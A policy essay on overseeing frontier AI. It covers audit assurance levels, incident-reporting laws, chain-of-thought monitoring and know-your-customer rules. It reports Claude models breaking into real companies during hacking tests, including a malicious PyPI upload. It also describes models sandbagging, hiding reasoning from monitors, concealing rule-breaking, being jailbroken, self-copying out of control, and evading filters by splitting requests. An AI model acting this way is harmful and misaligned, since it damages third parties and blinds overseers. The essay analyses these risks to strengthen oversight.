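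| Apply safeguards based on the results | The safeguards were running at release | A strong attacker couldn't get past them |
| Protect unreleased models from theft | Access controls and logs were in place | They would stop a model that is good at hacking |
| Manage risks from internal use | Staff followed the monitoring rules | The model wasn't evading the monitoring |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The statements matched the company's evidence | The statements were true |

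Most of an Illinois audit belongs in the middle column. An auditor with access, records and legal backing can do that work about as well for next year's models as for this year's, even as the capability gap grows, because the auditor reaches few conclusions about the model itself.

Some audit questions require technical judgment. If a company replaces a promised biology test with a quicker one, the auditor has to decide whether the departure is material, which depends on how much the quicker test would miss. The ban on misleading statements creates a similar difficulty, because an auditor can't easily tell whether a developer is right that its model can't help with a weapon. However, the act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor can look at what the company knew and whether its evidence supported the claim. To do this well, the auditor needs a good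 understanding of how tests fail but doesn't need to be able to outperform the model.

The act treats the model as a possible adversary, since it requires the framework to cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" inside the company. But the auditor only has to determine whether the company followed its own plan for that risk, not whether the plan would work.

### Four levels of assurance

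In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine models and companies together. They warn that an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole. A company's public chatbot might be well controlled while an internal research model has far wider permissions, or the company might relax a safety filter a week after the auditors leave. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

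| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Most of what the company states |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results | The parts sampled are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
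| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and training data, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography |

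Brundage and colleagues thought in January that AAL-1 was already feasible and that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

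The Illinois audit doesn't match any of these levels. In the paper's example of an AAL-2 finding, the auditors repeat the company's capability tests and confirm that it followed its release rules. An Illinois auditor only has to check whether the company followed those rules.

At AAL-4, auditors assume that a rich and determined company will cheat wherever it can, so they rely on its word as little as possible. They use logs that reveal tampering and chips that can prove what software they are running, and they take some chips apart to check that nobody has altered them. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for revealing stolen models or computing power that the company has hidden. Brundage and colleagues call these audits "treaty-grade" and borrow the idea from arms control, because they think the United States and China might one day need them to verify an agreement on AI safety.

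### Is the company lying, or the model?

AAL-4 guards against deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues do mention sandbagging, which auditors would start to investigate at AAL-2 using their access to the model's internals, and AAL-3 adds more extensive research on those internals. But AAL-4 mostly adds secure logs, hardware checks and inspections. These can prove which model the company tested, on which chips, and what the model answered, but they can't prove that the model didn't deliberately underperform.

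The paper nevertheless claims that AAL-4 auditors would quickly detect any violation of the assumptions behind a company's main safety claims. This is too strong if one of those assumptions is that the model didn't deliberately underperform on a test, because an auditor could have an unforgeable record of such a test and still not know what the model can do.

The higher levels would help a great deal when people caused the deception, as in the British auditing game or at Volkswagen, because full records could reveal what those people did. If a model learned to hold back without anyone intending it, the records might contain nothing suspicious, and the auditor would have to detect the behaviour by examining the model itself.

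### When disclosure helps

Rost used political theory to compare six oversight arrangements and examine the same boundary between what overseers can check and what they must take on trust. Rost rated each arrangement, identified why overseers couldn't see what they needed to, and assessed whether disclosure would help.

| Arrangement | What blocks the overseer's view | Would disclosure fix it? |
|---|---|---|
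| Sentencing software | The maker's trade secrets | Yes |
| FDA review of medical devices | The number of devices | Partly |
| EU AI Act | Standards bodies turn principles such as fairness into technical rules with little democratic input | Partly |
| Nuclear inspection, as a model for AI | Inspectors can count centrifuges but not a model's abilities | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models may recognise tests and adapt to them | No |
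| Companies' voluntary commitments | Companies set, run and interpret their own checks | No |

Disclosure solves the problem of trade secrecy in sentencing software because the software doesn't change when its maker reveals how it works. Rost argues that disclosure fails when the system responds to being examined, or when the company controls both what it discloses and how that information is interpreted.

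These last two problems have different remedies, though. Voluntary commitments are opaque because nobody outside the company has a right to check them. An independent auditor with legal access would change that, however capable the model was. Illinois has partly done this, although each company still writes the rules that the auditor applies. Giving the auditor a legal right to see test results doesn't solve the problem of a model that adapts to its tests, because that problem comes from the model's capability.

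The nuclear case is the clearest example of verification that doesn't depend on the inspector's ability. An inspector can count centrifuges or measure traces of uranium without being as good a physicist as the people who built the plant. Auditors can count chips and training runs in a similar way, and much of AAL-4 relies on this, but they have no comparable way to measure what a model can do.

Rost concedes that the sample can't separate the effect of capable systems from that of weak institutions, since ranking the arrangements by age would fit the ratings about as well. The FDA has regulated since 1906, whereas the voluntary commitments date from 2023. The FDA showed the least strain, though it oversees more sophisticated systems than the courts do. This suggests that a strong institution can make up for at least some of the gap. Rost presents these patterns as hypotheses for other raters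 to test.

An FDA method could help auditors of AI companies. The maker of a medical device can agree with the agency in advance on which changes it may make without a new review. If frontier developers did the same, an auditor could check each model change against the agreed list. Rost warns that this too would stop working if the model learned to game the limits.

### Good records of a bad test

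Even an audit that checks only the developer's conduct depends indirectly on someone's ability to test the model. When an auditor confirms that a developer ran its promised biology test and respected the limit, investors and the public may conclude that the model is safe. But that conclusion is justified only if the test is reliable, and the auditor may have been unable to repeat it.

An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's tests. This would probably expose a company that had invented a score or reported only its best results. It wouldn't expose a test that was too weak to bring out the ability being tested, because the same test on the same model would probably give the same low score. To learn more, the auditor would need a better test, and would then face the same limits as the company's own testers.

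Models also produce some of the evidence that auditors must rely on. The British institute uses an AI monitor to help its staff search for cheating. OpenAI uses AI graders to count misbehaviour in its simulated conversations, so an auditor who accepts the count is relying on a model's judgement. Developers will probably give models more of this work as the models improve, although nobody appears to have measured how much of a typical company's safety evidence models already produce.

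Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise documents that are too sensitive to share with auditors. That would help with confidentiality, but the auditor couldn't compare the summary with the original. If the model under audit wrote the summary, the auditor would be trusting the system whose honesty was in question. A tamper-proof log wouldn't solve this, because it would show only that nobody changed the summary after the model wrote it.

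Auditors can reduce this risk without being as capable as the model. They could choose a different model to write the summaries, plant known faults in the documents to see whether the summaries mention them, and have one person with the right clearance read a random sample of the originals. These checks would catch careless summaries and crude omissions, but they would be less reliable against a model that could recognise the planted faults.

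### Who gets to check?

Even government evaluators often lack access and independence. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish between designing a test and controlling the resources it needs, including computers, funding and access to the model. They studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, and the roles of ten government bodies in three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control these resources were never more than partly independent.

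In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. Institutes in rich countries can be in the same position, since they make up most of the network and the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. The EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their study, which relies on published documents, can't show whether Kenya could have repeated the exercise alone. But it does show that an institute can contribute real expertise to an evaluation while others take charge of the testing.

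Adan and colleagues describe independent evaluators as able to choose what to test, publish what they find, keep working from one model to the next, and test aggressively without losing access. An Illinois auditor would only partly meet these conditions. The company chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the following year. It also redacts and publishes the report, and the act guarantees state officials access only to a redacted version.

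A New York bill from May 2026 would go further. According to the text in Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, the auditor would publish its own summary, officials could inspect the full report, and from 2029 companies could hire only state-accredited auditors. The bill's last recorded step was referral to a Senate committee.

Brundage and colleagues would add waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises accountants in the United States. They would also require auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. The Illinois act does not explicitly require this, though its reference to "generally accepted auditing standards" may do so implicitly.

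## Will incidents be noticed well enough to be reported?

An auditor may visit once a year, but a model can do harm at any time. Lawmakers rely on incident reporting to cover the time between audits. It requires a company to tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong.

Suppose an AI agent working on a firm's software copies the customer database to an outside server. Before the developer can report this and a regulator can learn from the report, someone has to notice that data has left, recognise that this was an incident and not a routine backup, and trace it to the agent rather than to a careless employee.

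An incident reaches the regulator only if every one of these steps works. If 100 incidents happen, and noticing, recognising, tracing and reporting each work 80% of the time, the regulator receives about 41 reports. If noticing falls to 20% and nothing else changes, it receives about 10. Officials would see reports fall by three-quarters and might well think that incidents had become less common.

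### What the law covers

The California Legislature defined a "critical safety incident" in SB 53, and New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly use almost the same words. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
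- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the company's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last kind doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

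The current text of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For developers of the most capable models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary code of practice, sets the reporting deadlines and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list.

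| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident happened |
| EU code | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |

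All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's rule already applies. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Digital Policy Alert gives the same date for Illinois.

The deadlines range from two to fifteen days, but they all start when the developer learns something about the incident, not when it happens. A company that stores its logs but never reads them hasn't discovered any incidents they record. The "reasonable belief" wording is stricter than California's because a company can't delay reporting by putting off a formal finding, but the deadline still doesn't start until the company learns the facts.

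The laws partly cover the earlier steps. Each state requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they identify incidents, though the company decides what to write. Members of the public can also file reports, and employees who raise serious dangers have some legal protection. The EU code requires more of developers who sign it. They have to monitor their models after release, search sources such as media reports and incident databases, and make it easy for users and other firms to tell them about problems. They also have to record relevant information in advance, because it "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of an incident. A company could do all of this and still miss an incident that its monitoring can't detect.

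### Three months to notice, three days to tell

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports finding, among 141,006 test runs, cases where Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations while looking for the hidden "flag" in a simulated exercise. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had left the connection open.

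Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Over four runs, it took passwords and other credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

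The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, had found all three by the next day, contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Anthropic therefore took about three months to notice the earliest and three days to start telling the people affected. A 72-hour deadline would have applied only to the time after discovery.

The two victim organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusion either. PyPI's automatic security system did remove the malicious package, so that harm was detected outside Anthropic. But a registry can remove a package without knowing who made it, and the link to Claude came from Anthropic's logs.

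A fourth incident went unnoticed for even longer, about seven months. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. Anthropic's first search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a batch of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this pass picked out. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

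Other organisations had similar accidents. Meta and Google have confirmed intrusions reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own tests on 4 August. In that case, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

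Anthropic could have found its incidents sooner without a more capable overseer. Claude had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the logs recorded what it did. The company concedes it could have checked the internet connections beforehand, watched the logs live or read more of the transcripts. The delay came mostly from a lack of attention, which money and staff can fix. The overseer's ability mattered more once the search grew to millions of transcripts, because no team of people can read that many and Anthropic had to rely on Claude.

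The state laws probably wouldn't have required a report on any of the four. Nothing suggests that anyone was hurt or that the damage came near $1 billion, and Anthropic found no attempt to deceive it. The EU code comes closer to requiring one, since it lists cyberattacks. However, the AI Act doesn't apply to testing before a model's release unless the test takes place "in real world conditions", and it's unclear whether a simulation that reaches the real internet by mistake counts.

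### What kind of incident was it?

Anthropic at first misjudged the incidents even though it had the full record. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded instead that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

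Experiments on the models helped change the verdict. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers also showed pieces of that evidence, without the rest of the transcript, to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. In follow-up questions, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

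A regulator with only a written report couldn't have done any of this. It would also have received the July version, because every deadline would have passed before September. The state laws allow a developer to amend its report but don't require it to. The EU code is better designed for a slow investigation, because it requires a developer to update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and to send a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it.

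The required contents of the reports differ as much as the timing. A report in California needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The EU code also requires developers to describe the chain of events, the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, and any related pattern of near misses, meaning situations that could have become serious incidents but didn't. California's definition has no category for near misses.

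California keeps the reports confidential. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. Confidentiality may make companies more candid with officials, but it also keeps useful warnings from their competitors. Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI had published an account of its own incident two days earlier. An anonymous summary the following January would have been much less likely to prompt that search.

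### Incidents a model would rather hide

Claude did not try to hide what it had done in these four cases, so they were about as easy to find as such incidents get. Routine scanning should catch similar ones much sooner. It would be less effective against a model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning or tampered with the records. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview occasionally concealed what they had done after breaking a rule.

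The search of 481 million transcripts is some evidence that hidden incidents are rare. Its first pass is the more convincing part because it looked for traces of network activity rather than admissions. But Claude then judged which of the flagged transcripts showed real harm, and it might have missed a well-disguised case. If the whole process had a 20% chance of catching any one hidden incident, and three had occurred, it would have found none of them about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

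This matters for the state definition because deception of the developer is the only one of its four categories that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. That makes it the best source of early warnings, but it is also the category in which the model acts to avoid detection. To report such an event, a developer has to conclude that its model deliberately deceived it. Even with a complete record, Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to form a view on whether Mythos 5 had believed what it wrote.

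### Why so much depends on written reasoning

Overseers rely heavily on a model's chain of thought for judgements like this. In a hacking exercise, the same commands can attack a simulated server or a real one, so the judgement depends largely on what the model knew. Reading the chain of thought is also the quickest way to follow a long run, and Claude's runs in the four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

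Anthropic's monitors show that a model's written reasoning can both help and mislead an overseer. One monitor, an AI system that reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's talk of a simulation led it to conclude that no real harm was taking place. It raised far more alarms when Anthropic hid the reasoning. But in the case of the internal research model, the monitor would probably have missed the intrusion if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. Developers also have newer monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, and these caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

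In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined how long such methods are likely to last. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit groups and universities, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. Chain of thought is currently the most informative signal, but it depends on models reasoning in text that people can read. Future models might reason in internal states that nobody can read, store memories in a form other than text, or keep learning between sessions.

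Overseers would then have to rely on other evidence. Watching a model's actions works when a harmful action is obvious, but isn't enough by itself. Methods that examine a model's internals are promising but immature.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* finds that existing oversight methods largely work on today's systems, and it doesn't predict imminent failure. Taylor (2026), in a personal comment, also called present oversight "pretty decent". The experts disagreed about whether models that reason in hidden states will become dominant, and about whether monitoring actions could be enough to prevent harm. Their forecasts are informed opinion rather than measurement. The most troubling point for incident reporting is that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed.

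Monitoring is already under some pressure because, as UK AISI notes, models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. A move to models that reason in hidden internal states would severely weaken current monitoring.

Taylor thinks the main problem is that models are becoming more capable: better at subverting oversight, more aware of their situation, and able to do work that people find harder to follow. If that is right, the problem comes with general progress rather than from a mistake a developer could correct, and an overseer with the same logs, staff and legal powers would learn less from each new model.

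Developers could also damage the signal by accident. Suppose a developer penalises a model in training for taking shortcuts, and the penalty mistakenly covers the model's written reasoning too. The model might keep taking shortcuts but learn not to mention them. An overseer who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would then report an improvement, even if the total hadn't changed. A simple remedy would be to keep such penalties away from the written reasoning.

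### Harms that anyone can see

Aviation and medicine have long relied on incident reports, but their failures are often easier to notice than AI's. When an airliner crashes, people know that something went wrong even if they don't understand the cause. Authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes in under five months, well before investigators published their final reports. Pilots can also see many near misses for themselves, and NASA has collected confidential reports of them since 1976.

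Doctors can also report a harm they can't explain. In 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked a wave of severe limb defects in newborns to thalidomide, a sedative the mothers had taken during pregnancy. The defects were normally so rare that a cluster of them stood out. Scientists worked out how the drug causes the damage only decades later.

The harm from the painkiller Vioxx was much harder to notice. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks, which are so common that a doctor treating one had little reason to suspect a pill. Researchers needed a comparison group to see the pattern. Merck, the drug's maker, withdrew it in 2004, five years after American regulators approved it, when a trial showed more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking a placebo.

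Some AI harms are easy to notice. People who know nothing about AI will complain about a power cut, a crashed vehicle, an emptied bank account or a deleted database. Somebody still has to trace the harm to a model, but that depends largely on records, which a legislature can require the companies involved to keep and to hand over to investigators.

Others are more like Vioxx. If a model gave slightly worse medical advice than its predecessor across millions of conversations, no single patient or doctor would have reason to complain. A regulator could still detect the harm by comparing people who used the model with similar people who didn't, without understanding how the model works. It would need access to the data and enough time to collect it.

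The remaining harms may have no visible victim, at least at first. Copying a database leaves the original in place, which may be partly why the two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed Claude. If a model deliberately ignores a flaw in software it is reviewing, or inserts a subtle error into safety research, nobody is hurt that day and nothing stops working. In these cases, a report depends almost entirely on the developer's own monitoring.

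A regulator could at least ask how good that monitoring is. A developer could stage incidents in its own systems without telling the monitoring team, then report how many the team found. If the team caught 18 of 20 staged incidents, a report of no real incidents would be much stronger evidence that none had occurred than if the team had caught two. The detection rate would be most reliable for crude incidents, because the people staging them may not be able to conceal their actions as well as the model could.

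## Do know-your-customer rules depend on outsmarting the model?

Incident reports come after the harm. Know-your-customer rules, or KYC, are meant to keep dangerous people from getting the means to cause it.

Banks have worked under know-your-customer rules for decades. An American bank opening an account must collect the customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and check them against documents or databases. For a company, it usually also has to find out who owns or controls the business. The bank then monitors the account and must report cash transactions above $10,000, which takes only arithmetic. It must also report transactions that look suspicious, and deciding which ones do takes judgement. European banks have similar duties, and a single EU regulation will apply to them directly from July 2027.

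The bank therefore establishes who the customer is and judges whether the customer's activity is dangerous. It needs to understand the activity only to make that judgment.

### Renting chips, using models, ordering DNA

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers through programmes that the law firm Blank Rome likened to those of banks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the companies would also have to report any deal with a foreign person that they knew could result in a large model useful for malicious hacking. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, is based on a copy of the rule from March 2025, when it was still a proposal.

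A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows they will go into a data centre serving certain foreign companies on a large scale. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions. The EU's AI Act doesn't require cloud companies to identify their customers.

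No general American law requires developers to check who uses their models. The Commerce Department restricted access to two models by users' nationality in June 2026, but lifted the restriction after 18 days. The EU's voluntary code of practice lists access for vetted users among the safeguards a developer may choose.

Rules for synthetic DNA are further along. Laboratories order DNA from commercial suppliers, and a malicious customer could try to order parts of a dangerous virus. A White House policy issued on 5 November, fully in force from October 2027, requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the requirements. Suppliers must verify customers, run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) through government-tested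 screening software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job the software hasn't authorised.

The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, but two bipartisan bills in Congress could close that gap. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring DNA suppliers to conduct screening as part of a Biotech Act. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements may spread screening abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

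### Who is asking, and for what?

These rules divide the work between identity and judgement quite differently.

| Rule or practice | What someone must establish about the customer | What someone must judge about the request |
|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts | Name, address and owners | Whether a transaction is suspicious |
| Cloud proposal, 2024 | Identity of foreign customers | Whether the work could produce a model useful for hacking |
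| Remote-access rule, 2026 | Location of headquarters and ultimate parent | Only the amount of computing power |
| DNA policy, 2026 | Identity | Whether the sequence is dangerous |
| June 2026 directive on Claude | Nationality | Nothing |
| Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners | Whether the organisation has approval | Less than for the public version |
| Claude Fable 5 for the public | Little | Whether a request could help an attacker |

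Identity checks rely on institutions such as passport offices, company registers and banks. A passport office can confirm a customer's identity just as reliably when she wants to use a more capable model. AI makes forgery easier, and a convincing picture of a passport might fool a clerk who looks only at the picture. But the clerk can also check the digital signature on the passport's chip, which a forger couldn't fake without the issuing government's signing key.

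An identity check reveals little about what a customer intends. Better models don't make these checks less accurate, but they let each dangerous customer who passes one do more damage.

Checks that require judgement are more vulnerable when the model is more capable than the overseer. DNA screening software can easily match an order against a list of known dangerous sequences, but an order that resembles nothing on the list is harder to assess because the software would have to predict what the DNA does. Researchers have found that screening tools can miss some harmful sequences designed with AI.

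If screening software misjudges an order, the customer's identity may also go unchecked. Under the American framework that the new policy replaced, suppliers had to verify a customer's legitimacy when an order contained a sequence of concern, according to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). If the software missed the sequence, nothing prompted the check. By 2030, the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Laws and money could achieve the first goal, but the second will get harder to reach if AI tools for designing sequences improve faster than the tools for screening them.

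For Fable 5, Anthropic relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests they flag as dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. This wide margin makes up for the classifiers' imperfect accuracy, but it inconveniences honest users.

Even an overseer who understands a request perfectly sometimes can't judge it without knowing who is asking. For example, a bank's security team and a burglar might ask a model, in the same words, to find the flaws in the same software. Anthropic therefore offers Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to organisations it has vetted for defensive work.

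### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included the company's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

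The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters like this one, but such letters normally restrict dealings with specific firms, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. The legal basis was also new. Three of the department's advisory opinions had treated remote use of software as outside export controls, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued. On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" of Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

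Anthropic couldn't carry out the order as written because it lacked proof of each user's nationality. If it had already held that proof, it could have complied without shutting out Americans, and a more capable overseer would have made no difference.

But nationality was a poor test for this danger, because the trick worked just as well for an American. Anthropic says the trick also gave attackers little, because every model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The lasting fix was a new classifier Anthropic trained, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

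Vetting suits the problem better, because it considers what an organisation does and not just where its staff were born. The partners readmitted on 26 June operate or defend critical infrastructure. A company can investigate a short list of such organisations, but not the hundreds of millions of people who had access to Fable 5.

### Twenty controls and the people they stop

Account checks and classifiers are two of many controls a company can apply while a model is in use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty of them, drawing on technical documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Six monitor use, for example by tracing requests to an account. Seven verify records or claims about the system, and seven restrict what it can do.

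Fifteen of the twenty already have working commercial components, but these don't yet amount to regulatory controls. Ansari describes the companies' account checks, for example, as "not full regulatory KYC". A second rater independently scored seven of the twenty for readiness and gave five of them the same score as Ansari.

Ansari then asked whom each control would stop. The analysis covers four kinds of adversary: a developer, a deployer (who runs the model for others), a user, and someone who retrains the model. Each appears at three levels of resources, up to those of a state. For users and deployers, this is how many of the twenty controls Ansari rated adequate:

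| Adversary's resources | Malicious user | Malicious deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

Against a state-level deployer, seventeen controls are inadequate and three offer partial protection. A state can run a model on its own machines, where a platform's logs, filters and account checks don't apply. The three partially protective controls are two cryptographic methods and limits on how much each customer can use. The rating for usage limits seems generous, because a state with its own copy of the model and enough chips has no supplier to limit it.

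The adversaries in Ansari's study are people, companies and states, and it doesn't test what a model might do on its own. But the reason for the failures also applies to models. If a model copied itself to outside servers, it would leave the developer's filters and logs behind, just as a state does.

The falling numbers for users are a weaker guide because Ansari ranked adversaries by their resources, not their intelligence. A highly capable agent might get past filters as well as an intelligence service can, but it lacks a state's ability to issue genuine passports to invented people, set up companies and build data centres. A model that needed chips or money would have to get them from somebody, so a supplier's identity checks might hinder it more than they would hinder a state.

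### When the customer is a program

KYC rules assume that the dangerous party is a human customer, or a company that people control. AI agents make that assumption less reliable. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026).

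Suppose an agent like this rents a server. The cloud company checks the account and finds a real person with a valid bank card. The company now knows whose account it is, but not whether that person decided to rent the server.

When a lawyer or a shell company acts for someone else, banks ask who is behind the transaction. Suppliers could likewise require agents to identify themselves and name the person they act for. If a criminal had sent the agent, investigators would then have somebody to question. The rule would help much less if the agent had gone beyond its instructions, because its owner might be honest, properly identified and unaware of the purchase.

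Something close to this has already happened. The credentials that Mythos 5 used inside the security company's systems came from one of the company's own machines, so a check would have shown that they were genuine.

To open an account that couldn't be traced to an owner, an agent would have to use a stolen identity or get a person to lend one. That is an obstacle, especially because an accomplice can confess, but it matters only if most suppliers check identities. Monrad and colleagues also want enough uncertainty about suppliers' policies that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers would let an order through. Agents could weaken that protection by making enquiries far faster than a person can.

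The volume of requests is another difficulty. Ansari points out that KYC for training runs deals with large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs. Everyday use of a model consists of small requests, many generated by programs, and there are too many for compliance officers to ask about each one.

### Twenty accounts, one project

Bank customers sometimes break a large cash deposit into small ones so the bank won't report it. This is called structuring, and it is a crime in the United States. Users of AI models can split up a dangerous project in the same way.

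Suppose a project takes 20 questions, a company's filter has a 20% chance of flagging each one, and staff investigate any account with three flags. A user who asks all 20 from one account has about a 79% chance of being investigated. If the user asks each question from a different account, no account can get more than one flag, so staff investigate none of them.

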